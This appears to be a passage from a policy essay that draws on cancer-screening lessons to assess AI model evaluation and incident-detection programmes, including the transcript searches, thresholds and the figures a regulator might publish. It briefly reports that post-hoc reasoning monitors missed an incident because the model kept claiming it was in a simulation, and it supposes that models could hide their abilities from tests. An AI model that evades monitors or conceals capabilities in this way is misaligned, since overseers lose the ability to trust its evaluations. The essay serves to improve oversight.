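Hindsight can distort a review of missed cases. Once radiologists know that a woman had cancer, a faint shadow on her old mammogram may look obvious. Reviewers of an AI incident should therefore read the model's original evaluation alongside those of models that caused no incident, without knowing which is which.

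Reviewers first have to learn that an incident has happened. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 test transcripts (records of what a model did) and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company came across these in August while collecting material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents, and found a fourth incident in them.

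Anthropic then ran a two-stage screen on about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. The result is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of sensitivity. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Reviewing a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage cleared would give better evidence of what the search missed.

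Known incidents are also useful for testing changes to a programme. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, but monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to classify the incident as having no real stakes. A regulator could keep a similar collection of past misses and try every revised test on it. Good results would not prove that the test catches new kinds of danger, since its designers would know the old cases.

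### How Japan ended neuroblastoma screening

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve cells that mainly affects young children. In 1984 Japan began testing the urine of six-month-old babies for substances that these tumours release. Doctors diagnosed many more cases, and most of the children did well. This did not prove that screening had saved them, because some neuroblastomas in babies disappear without treatment.

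Two studies published in 2002 compared children screened for neuroblastoma with unscreened children. In Quebec, Woods and colleagues followed nearly half a million children whose parents could have them tested at three weeks and six months. Deaths from the disease were no less common among them than among children in Ontario and other places without screening.

In Germany, Schilling and colleagues compared almost 1.5 million children screened at about one year of age with 2.1 million in areas that didn't offer the test. Screening found tumours in 149 children, three of whom died. Doctors later diagnosed 55 children who had tested negative, and 14 of them died. The test caught 73% of these cases, but it tended to catch the less deadly ones. The screened group had 1.3 deaths per 100,000 children, and the other group had 1.2. The researchers estimated that seven in every 100,000 screened children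 had an unnecessary diagnosis, about two-thirds of those diagnosed through screening.

Japan ended its programme in 2003, after 19 years, but Hiyama and colleagues (2008) later found lower mortality among children born during the screening years than among those born before. Treatment also changed over that time, so the German comparison of children born in the same years is more convincing.

AI screening could fail in the same way. An evaluation might catch models with familiar dangers, which their developers would have restricted anyway, and miss those that can hide their abilities. Most of its positive results would be correct, but it would prevent little harm. Regulators could not detect this with a comparison like the German one, because developers tend to release the same model in many countries at once, leaving no unscreened region.

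### When to change or end an AI programme

Erben and colleagues suggest raising a compute threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models it captures. They would lower it only as a last resort, because that could bring in many older systems. Following this advice is risky without also evaluating a sample of unflagged models. Evaluations of flagged models can reveal the threshold's false positives but not its false negatives, so the evidence would always favour raising it.

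A fairer check would apply the same evaluation to models just above and just below the cut-off. If dangerous models are equally common on both sides, the cut-off is not separating dangerous models from safe ones there, and the regulator should move it or use another trigger. Too few models may fall near the cut-off in one year to compare the two sides, so the regulator may have to combine results from several years.

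A long run of harmless results is not enough to justify ending the programme. Suppose, as before, that an evaluation costs a tenth as much as a wrongful restriction and that a miss is 49 times as bad as one. The strict evaluation catches 85% of dangerous models and wrongly restricts 5% of harmless ones. If a share p of the models is dangerous, testing a model is just worth its cost when:

p × 0.85 × 49 = 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.05

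The solution is about 0.36%. By the rule of three, the regulator would need about 830 evaluations that find no dangerous model to be confident that the share is no higher than this. The EU's unit would take 23 years to complete them, and the models would have changed completely by then.

Other evidence could justify a change much sooner. The regulator should replace an evaluation that every new model fails. If testers can easily get past the safeguards on flagged models, money would be better spent on the safeguards than on more screening. If most serious incidents involve models the programme cleared or never flagged, it needs a different trigger or evaluation. The regulator should write such conditions down before the programme starts and give the programme an expiry date, so somebody has to make the case for renewing it.

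### Figures to publish every year

Dutch officials were able to raise the cut-off of their stool test halfway through the first year because researchers were monitoring the results. An AI regulator could publish a short set of figures each year for the same purpose. The examples below use the 1,000 models and the strict evaluation, with independent errors.

| Measure | Example | What a poor result could mean |
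|---|---|---|
| Positives: models flagged | 88 of 1,000 | A sharp rise suggests that the cut-off is out of date |
| Follow-up: flagged models evaluated by the deadline | 88 of 88 | A lower figure means that models are getting lost between stages |
| Confirmations: flagged models that the evaluation also flags | About 12 of 88 | A very low figure suggests that the trigger is too broad |
| Waiting time: median and longest | 20 and 30 days (invented) | Long waits increase the cost of false alarms |
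| Misses: dangerous models in the random sample | 0 of 60, so up to about 46 of 912 | Any confirmed case calls for a review of the trigger |

The regulator should also publish the number of incidents involving models that it had cleared or never flagged, and any harm that occurred during tests. It should give counts as well as percentages, because with only a few dozen models, one extra case can change a percentage greatly. It should report inconclusive results separately, because otherwise it could make its confirmation rate look better or worse by moving them between categories.

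Nobody could compile this table for the unpublished American framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials had declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. An agency could keep its test questions secret and still publish how many models it tested, how many it flagged and how long their developers waited.
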